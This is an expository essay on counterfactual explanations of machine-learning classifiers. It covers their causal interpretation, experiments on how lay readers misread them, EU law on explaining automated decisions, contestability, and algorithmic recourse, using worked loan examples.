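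Suppose a program gives a score of 1 to people with a job and 0 to everyone else. The file also records whether they pay payroll tax, but the program ignores that entry. In the data, half the people have a job and pay the tax, and the other half do neither. Someone with two "yes" entries scores 1, which is 0.5 above average. If we average over people who share the known values, each entry gets credit for 0.25, because knowing that someone pays the tax tells us that they have a job. If we average over everyone, the job entry gets the full 0.5 and the tax entry gets nothing. The second answer correctly describes the program, because changing the tax entry never changes the score.

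*Rule of Thumb* objects to such tests. It argues that if a model has learned only associations, its predictions for inputs that never occur in the data cannot be taken to show how it behaves. The objection would apply here, because nobody in the example has a job without paying payroll tax. But the program does have an output for that combination, and we can tell from this output that it ignores the tax entry. The objection is right that the output doesn't show what real people with a job and no payroll tax would do.

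The loan example shows how changing a classifier's input differs from changing an applicant's actual circumstances. The two causal models from the previous section produce the same data, but income affects spending in one and spending affects income in the other. The table gives the share of applicants who would get the loan in three situations.

| Situation | If income drives spending | If spending drives income |
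|---|---|---|
| A clerk enters an income of 1.5 in every file | 69% | 69% |
| We look only at applicants who already earn 1.5 | 58% | 58% |
| Every applicant really receives an income of 1.5 | 58% | 69% |

An applicant with an income of 1.5 gets the loan if she spends no more than 0.5. When the clerk enters 1.5 as everyone's income, their actual spending doesn't change, so the 69% of applicants who spend 0.5 or less get the loan. This result is the same in both models. Among people who already earn 1.5, a smaller share qualifies because they spend more on average. A real change in income affects spending only in the first model, so nobody can predict the effect of real raises without knowing which model is true.

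James Woodward's theory of causal explanation, summarised in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021), supports calling the clerk's change an intervention. As in a structural causal model, an intervention on *X* replaces the usual causes of *X*. It must also affect *Y* only through *X*, without changing how *Y* depends on its other causes. Relative to a given set of variables, *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if some change to *X* would change *Y* while all the other variables stay fixed.

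Typing 1.5 into the income field meets these conditions. The typed number replaces whatever the applicant earned, it affects the decision only through that field, and the lender's rule still treats expenditure as before. The decision changes, so the income entry is one of its direct causes. Holding everything else fixed is often unrealistic for people, whose bills may rise with their pay, but it is usually easy with the fields in a file. It is harder when software calculates one field from others, such as a debt-to-income ratio, because an analyst then has to decide whether to change the ratio itself or the income used to calculate it.

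This reply also meets Sokol and Flach's condition, at least for claims about the lender's answer. They ask for a causal model, and the classifier provides the relevant part of one, the equation that determines the decision. Submitting altered files is also an experiment, which goes beyond the mere observation that Sokol and Flach say yields only a "reason".

Separating two kinds of claim clarifies the dispute. A model-level claim is about what changes the classifier's output, while a world-level claim is about what changes things outside the classifier, such as whether someone repays a loan or recovers from an illness. The four-step argument counts against reading a counterfactual explanation as a world-level claim, and the interventionist reply supports reading it as a model-level one. Freiesleben makes a similar distinction and says we can draw conclusions about the real process from the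 model only if the model, and the way we translate real features into inputs, preserve the essential structure of that process.

### How much causal information an instance gives

White and d'Avila Garcez accept that counterfactual instances can identify causes of an output, but they call such instances "at best, shallow causal explanations". Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate who earns $32,000, learns that the bank would have given him a loan if he earned $35,000. That doesn't tell him whether each extra dollar would have helped or whether nothing would have changed until he reached exactly $35,000. Nor does it tell him whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA.

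Woodward requires an explanation to include a generalisation that relates changes in the cause to changes in the effect. White and d'Avila Garcez therefore want explanations to include an equation as well as counterfactual instances. Their method, CLEAR, fits an equation to the classifier's outputs around the case being explained. In one example, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's status to married raised the network's probability to 0.57, while CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61. CLEAR reports this error of 0.04 so that readers can judge how well the equation fits.

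For the loan rule, the equation "score = income − expenditure" would be more informative than the single point (1.5, 0.5), because it would let the applicant work out the result of any change. The choice is harder for a complicated classifier. The equation is then only an approximation and may be too complex for a customer to follow, while a checked counterfactual is exactly right about one input. White and d'Avila Garcez suggest giving different people different amounts of detail, since a bank customer may only want to know which features mattered most.

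Others doubt that these methods identify causes reliably. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, cites Chou and colleagues, who argue that existing counterfactual methods lack a causal grounding, which leads to spurious correlations and incomplete explanations. A spurious correlation, the first of these problems, occurs when two things vary together without one affecting the other. That can easily happen with a real feature and a real outcome, but it can't explain why an output changes when an analyst changes only one input.

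A counterfactual can change several inputs at once. Suppose the lender requires an income of at least 1.5 and an expenditure of at most 0.2. Changing either entry alone would not get our applicant the loan, but changing both would. Woodward allows *X* to be a group of variables, so the pair counts as a cause. To exclude irrelevant changes, like the change of gender in the earlier loan example, we also need Fernández-Loría and colleagues' condition that the set is minimal.

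Chou and colleagues' objection that counterfactual explanations are incomplete is harder to answer. A nearest counterfactual can omit an input that also affects the decision, as the explanations for white law students omitted race. Someone who wants to contest a decision may need to know every cause, including inputs that matter only in combination, and a single counterfactual can't provide that even if it is true.

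The interventionist reply also works better for inputs than for the concepts people use to describe them. A doctor may want to know whether a network that examines chest X-rays responds to fluid around the lung, but the network receives pixels, and no field in the input records the fluid. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) uses images that people have labelled with such features, and applies a causal search algorithm to the labels and the network's predictions. The result may be that a feature causes the prediction, that the two share an unmeasured cause, or that the data can't distinguish between these possibilities. For example, the sickest patients may tend to have both fluid around the lung and a portable X-ray, and the network may respond to marks that the portable machine leaves on the image. The fluid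 would then be associated with the prediction without causing it.

The algorithm assumes that missing associations reflect missing causal links, so its results are less certain than those of a direct experiment on inputs. An analyst could run such an experiment by editing the fluid out of the image, but would have to be sure that the edit changed nothing else the network responds to.

### Pets and asthma

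Freiesleben's example of a loan applicant who gets her loan by claiming two pets she doesn't have is a good test of both views. In Janzing and colleagues' terms, she changes an input while the true feature stays the same. Her false claim causes the lender's answer to change, and calling the explanation a mere description of the boundary would leave that out. But the claim does not help her repay the loan.

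She could also acquire two real pets and report them honestly. The form would contain the same number, and the decision would be the same if nothing else changed. However, vet bills might raise her expenditure enough to lose her the loan. If she got the loan, her pets would be a cause of it, but probably not of repayment. Pet owners may repay more often because people with settled lives are more likely both to keep animals and to pay their debts. A classifier could reasonably use that association, but it would be no reason to expect getting a pet to make someone more likely to repay.

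In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model gave a lower risk to patients with a history of asthma. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they tended to send them to intensive care. The extra care worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

Suppose that, under ordinary care, 10% of patients without asthma die and 15% of those with asthma do. Intensive care cuts the death rate for patients with asthma to 5%, and hospitals give it to all of them and to nobody else. The recorded death rates would then be 10% for patients without asthma and 5% for those with it. If a classifier labels patients "low risk" when their predicted risk is below 8%, a patient without asthma could receive the explanation "if you had had asthma, the model would have called you low risk".

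This is true of the model, and it would be very useful to a doctor checking whether the model was safe. The claim about the world, that asthma would have lowered the patient's risk, is also true under the hospital's existing practice if the groups with and without asthma don't differ in other ways. With asthma, the same patient would have gone to intensive care, and the risk would have fallen from 10% to 5%. If care had stayed the same, asthma would have raised the risk from 10% to 15%.

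The classifier becomes dangerous if the hospital uses it to decide who needs intensive care. Patients with asthma would lose the treatment that made them low risk, and at least 15% of them would die. So even an explanation that correctly identifies a causal effect in the world can mislead, because it doesn't show that the effect works through treatment.

### Sorting the causal questions

Some of the confusion comes from the word "counterfactual", which researchers in causal inference and explainable AI use differently. In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) treat a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part did not happen. Researchers in causal inference choose the "if", such as a medical treatment, and estimate what would follow. Researchers in explainable AI choose the "then", such as an accepted application, and search for inputs that would produce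 it. In recruitment, for example, a causal researcher might ask whether race affects the chance of an interview, while a rejected candidate given an explanation of the model's prediction might learn that a CV mentioning Python and AI would have changed it.

Causal inference also usually estimates average effects over groups, whereas an explanation can be about one person, because the classifier can be run on two versions of that person's file.

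Shmueli and colleagues summarise the contrast by calling the relationship in causal inference "causal" and the one in explainable AI "correlation". The second label conflates two relationships. A classifier learns correlations from its training data, but the effect of an input on its output is causal. Elsewhere, Shmueli and colleagues themselves write that explainable AI aims to describe what causes a model to generate a prediction.

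Karimi proposes sorting all explanation methods by the causal question they answer. Two of his six questions are about what explains the data's distribution and what factors generate the data. Two are about how the model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work. The last two are about why the model made a decision and why that decision would have been different for a different input. Answering "Why are most successful applicants male?" therefore requires a causal model of the world, while answering a question about feature weights requires a causal model of the classifier.

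Counterfactual explanations belong with the last question, but here the scheme leaves an ambiguity. Karimi's example of a question about a decision is "How can I change my loan rejection?" The applicant might be asking what a different file would have produced, or what would happen if she got a raise. Only the first answer follows from the lender's equation alone. (Whether acting on an explanation works is a separate problem.)

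Karimi also gives two theorems. Under standard assumptions, the true structural causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions accurately and completely. It is also necessary, in that any model with a different equation or a different distribution of background factors gets at least one answer wrong. This second theorem is weaker than it sounds, because its proof assumes that the six questions can distinguish any two models under consideration, so a wrong model must get at least one answer wrong. It also does not show that each question requires the whole model. In both versions of the loan example, for instance, an applicant with an income of 1.5 and an expenditure of 0.5 gets the loan, whichever way income and spending affect each other.

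Karimi presents the theorems as an ideal and accepts that people need different amounts of causal knowledge for different purposes. Explanations based on correlations may be enough to detect patterns or biases, for example, but not to plan an intervention.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) instead sorts questions about neural networks by Pearl's three levels. It places the question of which outputs are likely for a given input at the lowest level, association. This seems to conflict with Janzing and colleagues, who treat setting the inputs as an intervention, but the difference has little effect when every input is fixed, because a deterministic program then gives the same output whether an analyst chose the inputs or they came from a real application. The distinction between association and intervention matters when only some inputs are fixed, as in the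 payroll example, or when the question is about real incomes and bills.

### Accurate models and faithful explanations

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even if a classifier predicts repayment perfectly and an explanation describes the classifier perfectly, it doesn't follow that the explanation reveals anything about what makes people repay. Researchers test a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happened, and they test an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison shows what caused the outcomes.

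Oh and Jin begin with networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, and explanations correctly showed which parts of an image affected their predictions, including the markers that distinguish left from right. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers helped the networks tell them apart. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

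The explanations described the networks correctly, but they showed the markers in the same way as real signs of disease. Researchers could tell the two apart only if they knew about medicine and where the images came from.

Testing at more hospitals caught this problem, but it can't catch every problem of this kind. Suppose that sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones everywhere the researchers can test. A model that responds to the disease and a model that responds to the position could then make identical predictions. To tell the models apart, researchers would need an image of a sick patient lying the way healthy patients do, which their data don't include. They could create one by editing an existing image, or look for a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both approaches require knowledge about the disease or the ward that measuring accuracy and faithfulness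 doesn't provide.

The same could be true of the loan rule. Imagine that careful people always keep a surplus of at least 1 and repay their debts, while careless people do neither. The lender's rule would predict repayment perfectly, and the counterfactual (1.5, 0.5) would describe the rule correctly. But a careless applicant who received a raise would still not repay. If care and surplus always went together, the lender could not learn this from past applicants, however many there were.

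Oh and Jin last consider a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every input and relies on no misleading feature. They argue that its internal steps may still differ from the real mechanism, because two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. A faithful description of the wrong model would misrepresent the phenomenon, and a scientist who happened to have the right one would believe something true only by luck.

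This argument is persuasive for explanations that describe a model's inner workings. It is less damaging to counterfactual explanations, which mention only inputs and outputs, because those would be the same for both models. If "every input" included people whose incomes someone had deliberately changed, the counterfactual would be right about whether a person with that income and expenditure repays, but it still wouldn't show how a raise would affect her spending. Establishing such agreement is the harder problem, because past records cover only people whose incomes nobody had changed to test the effect.

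Researchers could instead restrict training to models that respect known causal relationships. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model may describe the world correctly, but only because the researchers supplied the causal knowledge. The explanation would be no better supported than the researchers' assumptions.

Explanations still have a more modest use as a source of hypotheses. An explanation might suggest a cause that nobody had considered, but that cause needs some support from outside the model, such as an established theory or a way to test it, before it is even a serious candidate. To test whether higher incomes make people repay, for example, a lender could raise the incomes of randomly chosen borrowers and compare their repayments with those of the other borrowers.

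## Whether people read contrastive explanations as causal

An applicant who is told that she would have got the loan with an income of 1.5 learns something about the lender's program. She may also conclude that a raise would make her a more reliable borrower, which is a claim about the world. The distinction between model-level and world-level claims helps her only if she makes it herself, and little in ordinary language prompts her to do so.

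### Why "if only" sounds causal

People use counterfactuals to express causes and to identify them. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) cites an experiment about a runner who sprains an ankle, takes a painkiller that causes fatigue, and loses a race. People blame the painkiller more if they know that she could have taken one without this side effect than if the alternative would also have tired her, although the painkiller she took affected her the same way in both cases.

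*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) describes an eye-tracking study in which people who heard a causal statement looked at a single image, while people who heard a counterfactual looked at several, as if comparing what happened with what might have happened. The paper also reports that when people make up their own counterfactuals, they tend to undo something that was necessary for the outcome.

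So "if your income had been 1.5" is the kind of comparison from which people normally infer a cause. In conversation this inference is usually safe, because few people would say "if only she had taken the other painkiller" unless they thought the painkiller mattered. But a search algorithm can produce the same kind of sentence without anyone believing that the factor it mentions matters.

### Tom's salary and the office plant

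Tešić and Hahn tested whether counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions mislead people about causes. They asked 93 English speakers in the UK and Ireland to imagine that a friend, Tom, wanted advice on raising his salary. Thirty of them heard nothing about AI. Another 31 read that an AI system had used nine features to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 read the same prediction, plus a counterfactual explanation for each feature. According to one explanation, the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

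Some of the features plausibly affect pay, such as having an advanced degree or working in a particular sector. Owning an office plant or a smart watch seems irrelevant. Expensive clothes and haircuts and a rented penthouse are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one. The other two features were hours of sleep and frequent skiing trips.

For each feature, participants rated, from 0 to 100, whether they would expect people with that feature to earn more and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of earning more. They also rated their confidence. Someone who separates prediction from causation could expect penthouse tenants to be well paid without advising Tom to rent a penthouse.

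The table gives each comparison's p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ.

| Groups compared | Expecting higher pay | Recommending the change |
|---|---|---|
| No AI and prediction only | .03 | .74 |
| No AI and prediction with explanations | .002 | below .001 |
| Prediction only and prediction with explanations | .36 | below .001 |

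Participants who read the explanations were more willing to recommend the changes than either other group. But their ratings of how well the features predict were not significantly higher than those of participants who saw only the prediction. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations changed people's causal beliefs, and that greater faith in the system's predictive power can't explain the change. For education and sector, recommendations did not differ significantly between groups, perhaps because they were already high.

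The effect was small. Group membership accounted for about 3% of the variation in recommendations (eta squared = .03), and Tešić and Hahn call their experiment underpowered, meaning it had too few participants to detect such an effect reliably.

The p-values probably also overstate the evidence. Each participant rated nine features, but the test assumes that observations are independent. The effect size of 0.03 suggests that the analysis counted all 837 ratings separately, since the test statistic was 27 and the usual formula gives (27 − 2)/(837 − 3), or 0.03. With 93 observations, one per participant, it would have given 0.28. If the ratings were counted separately, a participant who gave advice readily could count as nine independent observations.

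Recommendations are also a flawed measure of causal beliefs. Someone might recommend an office plant because it is cheap and harmless, without believing it would raise Tom's pay. Tešić and Hahn tried to prevent this for some features by telling participants to assume that Tom had the time and money. But the story also said that the participant had found the AI system while looking for ways to help Tom, so participants could naturally have taken its explanations as suggestions. Asking directly whether buying a plant would raise Tom's pay would have been a better test. Also, no group received a different kind of explanation, such as a list of important features, so the effect may not be specific to counterfactuals.

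Salary was the only subject, and the researchers made up the features and the explanations. They could therefore include absurd cases, where a causal reading is easy to recognise as a mistake. But the results don't show how often people misread explanations from real lenders or employers, who would rarely say that a plant alone was enough.

The participants may also have been reasoning sensibly. An association is some evidence of a causal link, so learning that the system associates plants with high pay might justify a slightly higher recommendation. If so, they should also have rated plants as better predictors of pay, but there was no significant increase in that rating. A firmer test would directly compare the increases in the two ratings.

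### Adding a warning

Tešić and Hahn's second experiment repeated the three conditions of the first, each with and without a note about correlation and causation. It had 271 participants in six groups of 44 to 46. The note for people who received explanations said that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations were about those correlations, not about what causes higher salaries. Participants saw the note at the start and again before the questions.

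Without the note, the results were much like those of the first experiment. Compared with the prediction alone, explanations raised recommendations but not expectations about pay (p = .31). But this time the prediction alone also raised recommendations (p = .02).

Among people who received explanations, those who also saw the note gave lower recommendations than those who didn't (p = .01). Their recommendations no longer differed significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction. The note made no significant difference to any other rating or group. Both experiments used the same kind of test, so the same caution applies to the p-value for the note.

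The result is encouraging, but participants saw the note repeatedly and answered right after reading it. Some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. An applicant who reads a similar warning once, at the bottom of a refusal letter, might not remember it when she plans her budget.

The note could also be more precise. It says the explanations are about correlations, but they also correctly state what would change the system's answer. A lender could instead write, "We would have approved an application with an income of 1.5. This does not tell you what else would change if you earned more." Nobody has shown that this would work better, but it would warn the applicant without casting doubt on the true part of the explanation.

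More recent work also suggests that people need to be told what an explanation leaves out. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an application for a higher credit limit. Seven assumed that the features in the smallest change that would get the application approved were the most important. This is a mistake about the model, because a feature that the explanation leaves out may matter just as much. One participant kept making the mistake even after reading a separate explanation of which features mattered.

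Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells people when their question goes beyond what an explanation can show, says why, and offers a more suitable explanation. In an online study with 316 participants, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. But the study used feature attributions and charts of how the output changes with one feature, so it doesn't show how well the approach works for counterfactuals.

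### What other experiments measure

Most experiments on counterfactual explanations measure whether people understand or like a system rather than what they believe about causes. Warren and colleagues showed 127 people an app's decisions about whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. The counterfactual group read, for instance, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. The causal group read "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and a control group read only that he was over the limit. Participants judged 40 cases with feedback and then 40 without feedback or explanations.

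| Group | Participants | Correct answers | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's verdicts significantly more accurately than the control group, but not significantly more accurately than the causal group. It was more satisfied and more trusting than the causal group, so people preferred explanations phrased with "if" to those phrased with "because".

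This experiment can't show whether people read too much into counterfactuals, because the app used a standard formula for estimating blood alcohol. Whatever changed the app's result would also have changed a real person's blood alcohol, at least approximately, so a causal reading would have been right. Tešić and Hahn's examples of plants and penthouses separate a causal reading from one that is only about the model.

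Tešić and Hahn expect the effect on causal beliefs to be at least as large for topics that people know less about. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared counterfactual and causal explanations in a familiar domain, alcohol and driving, and an unfamiliar one involving chemicals. Adding questions about causes to such an experiment would test the prediction.

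Counterfactual explanations can also change what people decide to do. *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025) reports 13 experiments with 2,756 participants. In five of them, participants faced a risky choice and an AI system recommended the option people don't usually choose. A counterfactual explanation led participants to switch to that option. This doesn't necessarily mean they had formed a new causal belief, because an explanation may simply make people consider an option they would otherwise have ignored. In two other experiments, participants were helped equally to understand an app by statements about how things could have gone differently and statements about how they could still go differently.

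*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared four conditions in a house-price task: no explanation, feature importance scores, single-value counterfactuals, and counterfactuals with a range of values. Participants estimated both the true price and the AI system's prediction. The results did not confirm earlier findings that single-value counterfactuals improve understanding and trust. Asking for both estimates is a good way to separate participants' beliefs about the house from their beliefs about the system, but neither estimate shows what they think would raise the price.

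Experts may do better, but the evidence on them is indirect. Xuan and colleagues cite Kaur and colleagues, who found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists. They also cite Collaris and colleagues, who found that practitioners' expectations of feature importance scores did not consistently match the assumptions behind those scores. Given these findings, we can't assume that training prevents misreading, but they don't show whether experts read counterfactual explanations causally.

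The evidence that counterfactual explanations change people's causal beliefs comes mainly from two experiments by the same researchers. It supports the claim that lay readers can mistake an explanation of a system's output for an explanation of what causes things in the world, but it isn't enough to estimate how often they do.

### What European law asks for

European law now accepts something close to a counterfactual explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment firm, had automatically judged her unable to pay. Yet the information it later gave her suggested that her credit was very good, and it refused to disclose more, citing trade secrets.

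On 27 February 2025, the Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people in her position to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

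The Court then came close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed. It said that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the woman the extent to which "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. The Court allowed this kind of explanation but did not require it, and did not say that one counterfactual is always enough. It also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used. A nearest counterfactual may not achieve this by itself, as with the white law students whose explanations never mentioned race.

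The passage concerns information about the decision boundary rather than causal advice. The variation is in the data the system processes, and the result is the credit profile it produces. The passage does not require a company to say how a customer could earn more, or whether her spending would rise if she did. According to the Court, the explanation is mainly meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. They can do this only if they know how the company reached it, whereas advice would concern a later application.

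The survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes other laws that also focus on the decision. The EU's AI Act will entitle people to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the decision's main elements, but an amendment has postponed the relevant rules to December 2027. In the United States, lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, and a Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 will require explanations of consequential decisions. As the survey describes them, none of these laws requires a prediction of what would happen if the applicant changed her circumstances.

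### Whether an explanation is enough to contest a decision

If explanations exist mainly so that people can contest decisions, it matters whether they provide good grounds for doing so. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that counterfactual explanations usually don't. They judge a lender's decisions by the lender's own standard for how likely repayment must be. A decision is correct if it applies that standard to the true probability of repayment among people with the applicant's features. An applicant has good grounds to overturn a classifier's refusal if the correct decision was to lend.

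Suppose a rejected loan applicant learns that the lender would have accepted an almost identical application. She may reasonably think that two such similar applicants deserve the same decision. If she is right, the classifier must be wrong about one of them. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that there is then an error somewhere near her case, but not that it is in her own case.

In a slightly adapted version of their counterexample, a lender uses one feature, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the probability of repayment. The lender wants to accept everyone at 0.5 or above, but its faulty classifier accepts people between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses everyone else. An applicant at 0.2 receives the counterfactual 0.26. The classifier is right to refuse this applicant, and its mistake is that it would accept the very similar file at 0.26.

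Freiesleben and colleagues found a more realistic case by training a deep decision tree on German credit data. The tree rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant for 1,382. It is hard to see why asking for more money should help. The explanation is a good reason to distrust the tree, but the applicant might still not repay a loan.

They propose three other kinds of evidence:

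- *Disagreement between equally good models.* If 70 of 100 equally well-supported models refuse an applicant and 30 accept her, at least 30% of them must be wrong about her.
- *Wrong data.* The applicant proves that her file contains an error, and the classifier accepts the corrected file.
- *Missing information.* A student accused of cheating, for example, produces early drafts and handwritten notes that the system never considered.

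The argument from disagreement is weaker than it looks. A randomly chosen model has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, but the 30 models that accept her may be the ones in error, so it doesn't follow that a refusal by one of the other 70 has a 30% chance of being wrong. Disagreement does show that the lender's choice of model decided her case, and a lender with no good reason for that choice will find the refusal hard to defend.

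Correcting wrong data, by contrast, relies on a counterfactual instance. Suppose the lender recorded our applicant's expenditure as 0.5 when it was really zero. She could ask for the classifier's decision on an income of 1 and no expenditure, and learn that it grants the loan. This counterfactual supports her case because she can prove that it describes her actual circumstances. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data a lender holds about them and test a limited number of alternative inputs. They argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to this kind of evidence.

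They deliberately leave aside ethical objections, where counterfactual explanations are strongest. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) consider a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience. He would also have been hired if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the second counterfactual even though it involves a larger change. He can object simply because his race changed the decision, without showing that he would have done the job well or knowing anything about what causes good performance.

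Huang and Grote also require less evidence than Freiesleben and colleagues do. The evidence must show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, but it need not prove that the decision should be overturned. The suspicious German credit refusal might well meet this standard. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and both deny that a company has done enough by sending a single counterfactual.

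Getting the right explanation is difficult. An employer could tell Kenji about the missing year of experience and never mention race. Testing each protected feature separately might also miss discrimination, because a model could reject a woman of colour even if either her race or her gender were changed, but accept her if she were a white man. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of features.

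Some objections also require knowledge that the explanation doesn't contain. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model labels as at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would not have done so if he ate meat. This makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the usual reasoning doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual shows him where to object, but he needs medical knowledge to see why the model is probably wrong.

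Huang and Grote would let people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. The number of questions would need a limit, because enough answers could let an outsider reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Applicants would then have to choose carefully, and those without a case worker might run out of questions before finding the one that mattered.

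## When acting on a counterfactual explanation works

Many rejected applicants would rather know what to do before they apply again than argue that the lender got it wrong. Researchers use the term "recourse" for action a person can take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. A counterfactual explanation seems to provide recourse without any extra work, because "you would have got the loan with an income of 1.5" sounds much like "earn 0.5 more and you will get the loan".

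A counterfactual explanation might tell a rejected loan applicant that the lender would have accepted her file if her income had been higher. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that it doesn't follow that she will be accepted if she raises her income. The explanation describes an acceptable file but not how to obtain one. For the prediction to come true, she must be able to raise her income, the raise must leave the rest of her file as it was, and the lender must still use the same rule when she reapplies.

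Plečko and colleagues call the second of these requirements "independently manipulable features", the assumption that changing one feature leaves all the others unchanged. In a causal diagram of this assumption, arrows run from every feature to the decision and none run between features. Explanations are rarely presented with this assumption stated, but anyone who reads an explanation as advice relies on it.

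### How large a raise the applicant needs

The applicant earns 1 and spends 0.5, and the lender requires a difference of at least 1. Suppose each extra unit of income raises her expenditure by α. If her income rises by δ, she will earn 1 + δ and spend 0.5 + αδ, so she gets the loan if

(1 + δ) − (0.5 + αδ) ≥ 1.

This simplifies to (1 − α)δ ≥ 0.5, so if α is below 1, the smallest sufficient raise is 0.5/(1 − α). Plečko and colleagues give the same solution, although their displayed inequality has a sign error that makes expenditure fall as income rises.

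| α | Raise she needs | Income − expenditure after a raise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.4 | 1.125, granted |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1, granted |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.9, refused |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.7, refused |
| 1 | No raise is enough | 0.5, refused |

The explanation "earn 0.5 more" is exactly right only when α is zero. When α is 0.6, the applicant needs a raise two and a half times as large. When α is 1, she spends every extra unit she earns and never gets closer to the boundary, and when α is above 1, a raise takes her farther away. α can also be negative, for instance if a higher income lets her replace expensive debts with cheaper ones, and then a raise of less than 0.5 is enough.

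The lender's rule and the explanation are the same in every row. Only the applicant's circumstances differ, and nobody can learn about those by querying the classifier.

### When an action leads to the promised file

Suppose someone makes exactly the changes that a counterfactual instance lists. Karimi and colleagues prove that her features will then match that instance if, and in general only if, none of the features she acts on affects a feature she doesn't act on.

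The features she acts on take their values from the counterfactual instance, and the features her action can't affect stay the same. If there are no other features, her whole file matches the instance. If another feature depends on one she changed, it will normally change too, and the file won't match. There are exceptions, such as bills that rise only once her income passes some level. If no feature affects any other, every counterfactual instance meets the condition.

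Karimi and colleagues present this as the condition under which the action guarantees acceptance. But the "only if" part means the condition is necessary for reaching the promised file, and someone who misses that file may still get the loan. The next table shows the results of five actions for an applicant whose α is 0.6.

| What she does | Promised file | File she gets | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
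| Cuts her spending by 0.5 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Granted |
| Earns 0.5 more and holds her spending at 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | Granted |
| Earns 0.5 more | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.8) | Refused |
| Earns 0.25 more and cancels bills worth 0.25 | (1.25, 0.25) | (1.25, 0.4) | Refused |
| Earns 1.5 more | (2.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 1.4) | Granted |

Cutting her spending works because spending affects no other feature in this model. Earning more while holding her spending at 0.5 works because she acts on both features, but she has to forgo the 0.3 increase in spending that would normally follow the raise. The explanation leaves out this effort because the spending recorded in her file stays the same.

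The fourth action aims for the nearest counterfactual under Euclidean distance. It would succeed if she kept to a fixed budget of 0.25, whatever she earned. Cancelling bills lowers her spending by a set amount but doesn't stop it from rising with her income. Karimi and colleagues call the first kind of change a structural intervention and the second an additive one, and point out that people can't always choose between them. For example, an insulin injection adds to a patient's insulin level without switching off the body's own regulation of it.

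In the last row, the counterfactual instance differs from the file she will have, but the decision is the same for both. A nearest counterfactual lies on the boundary, so any unfavourable side effect leads to a refusal. A valid counterfactual well inside the accepted region leaves room for side effects and may be better advice, even though it gives less information about where the boundary is. How much room she needs again depends on α.

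A single action can also change several features that don't affect one another. Taking a better-paid job raises a person's income but resets her length of employment. If the lender rewards long service, following the advice to earn more could make her less likely to get the loan. Other features, such as a credit score, can't be set directly and change only through things like salary and savings.

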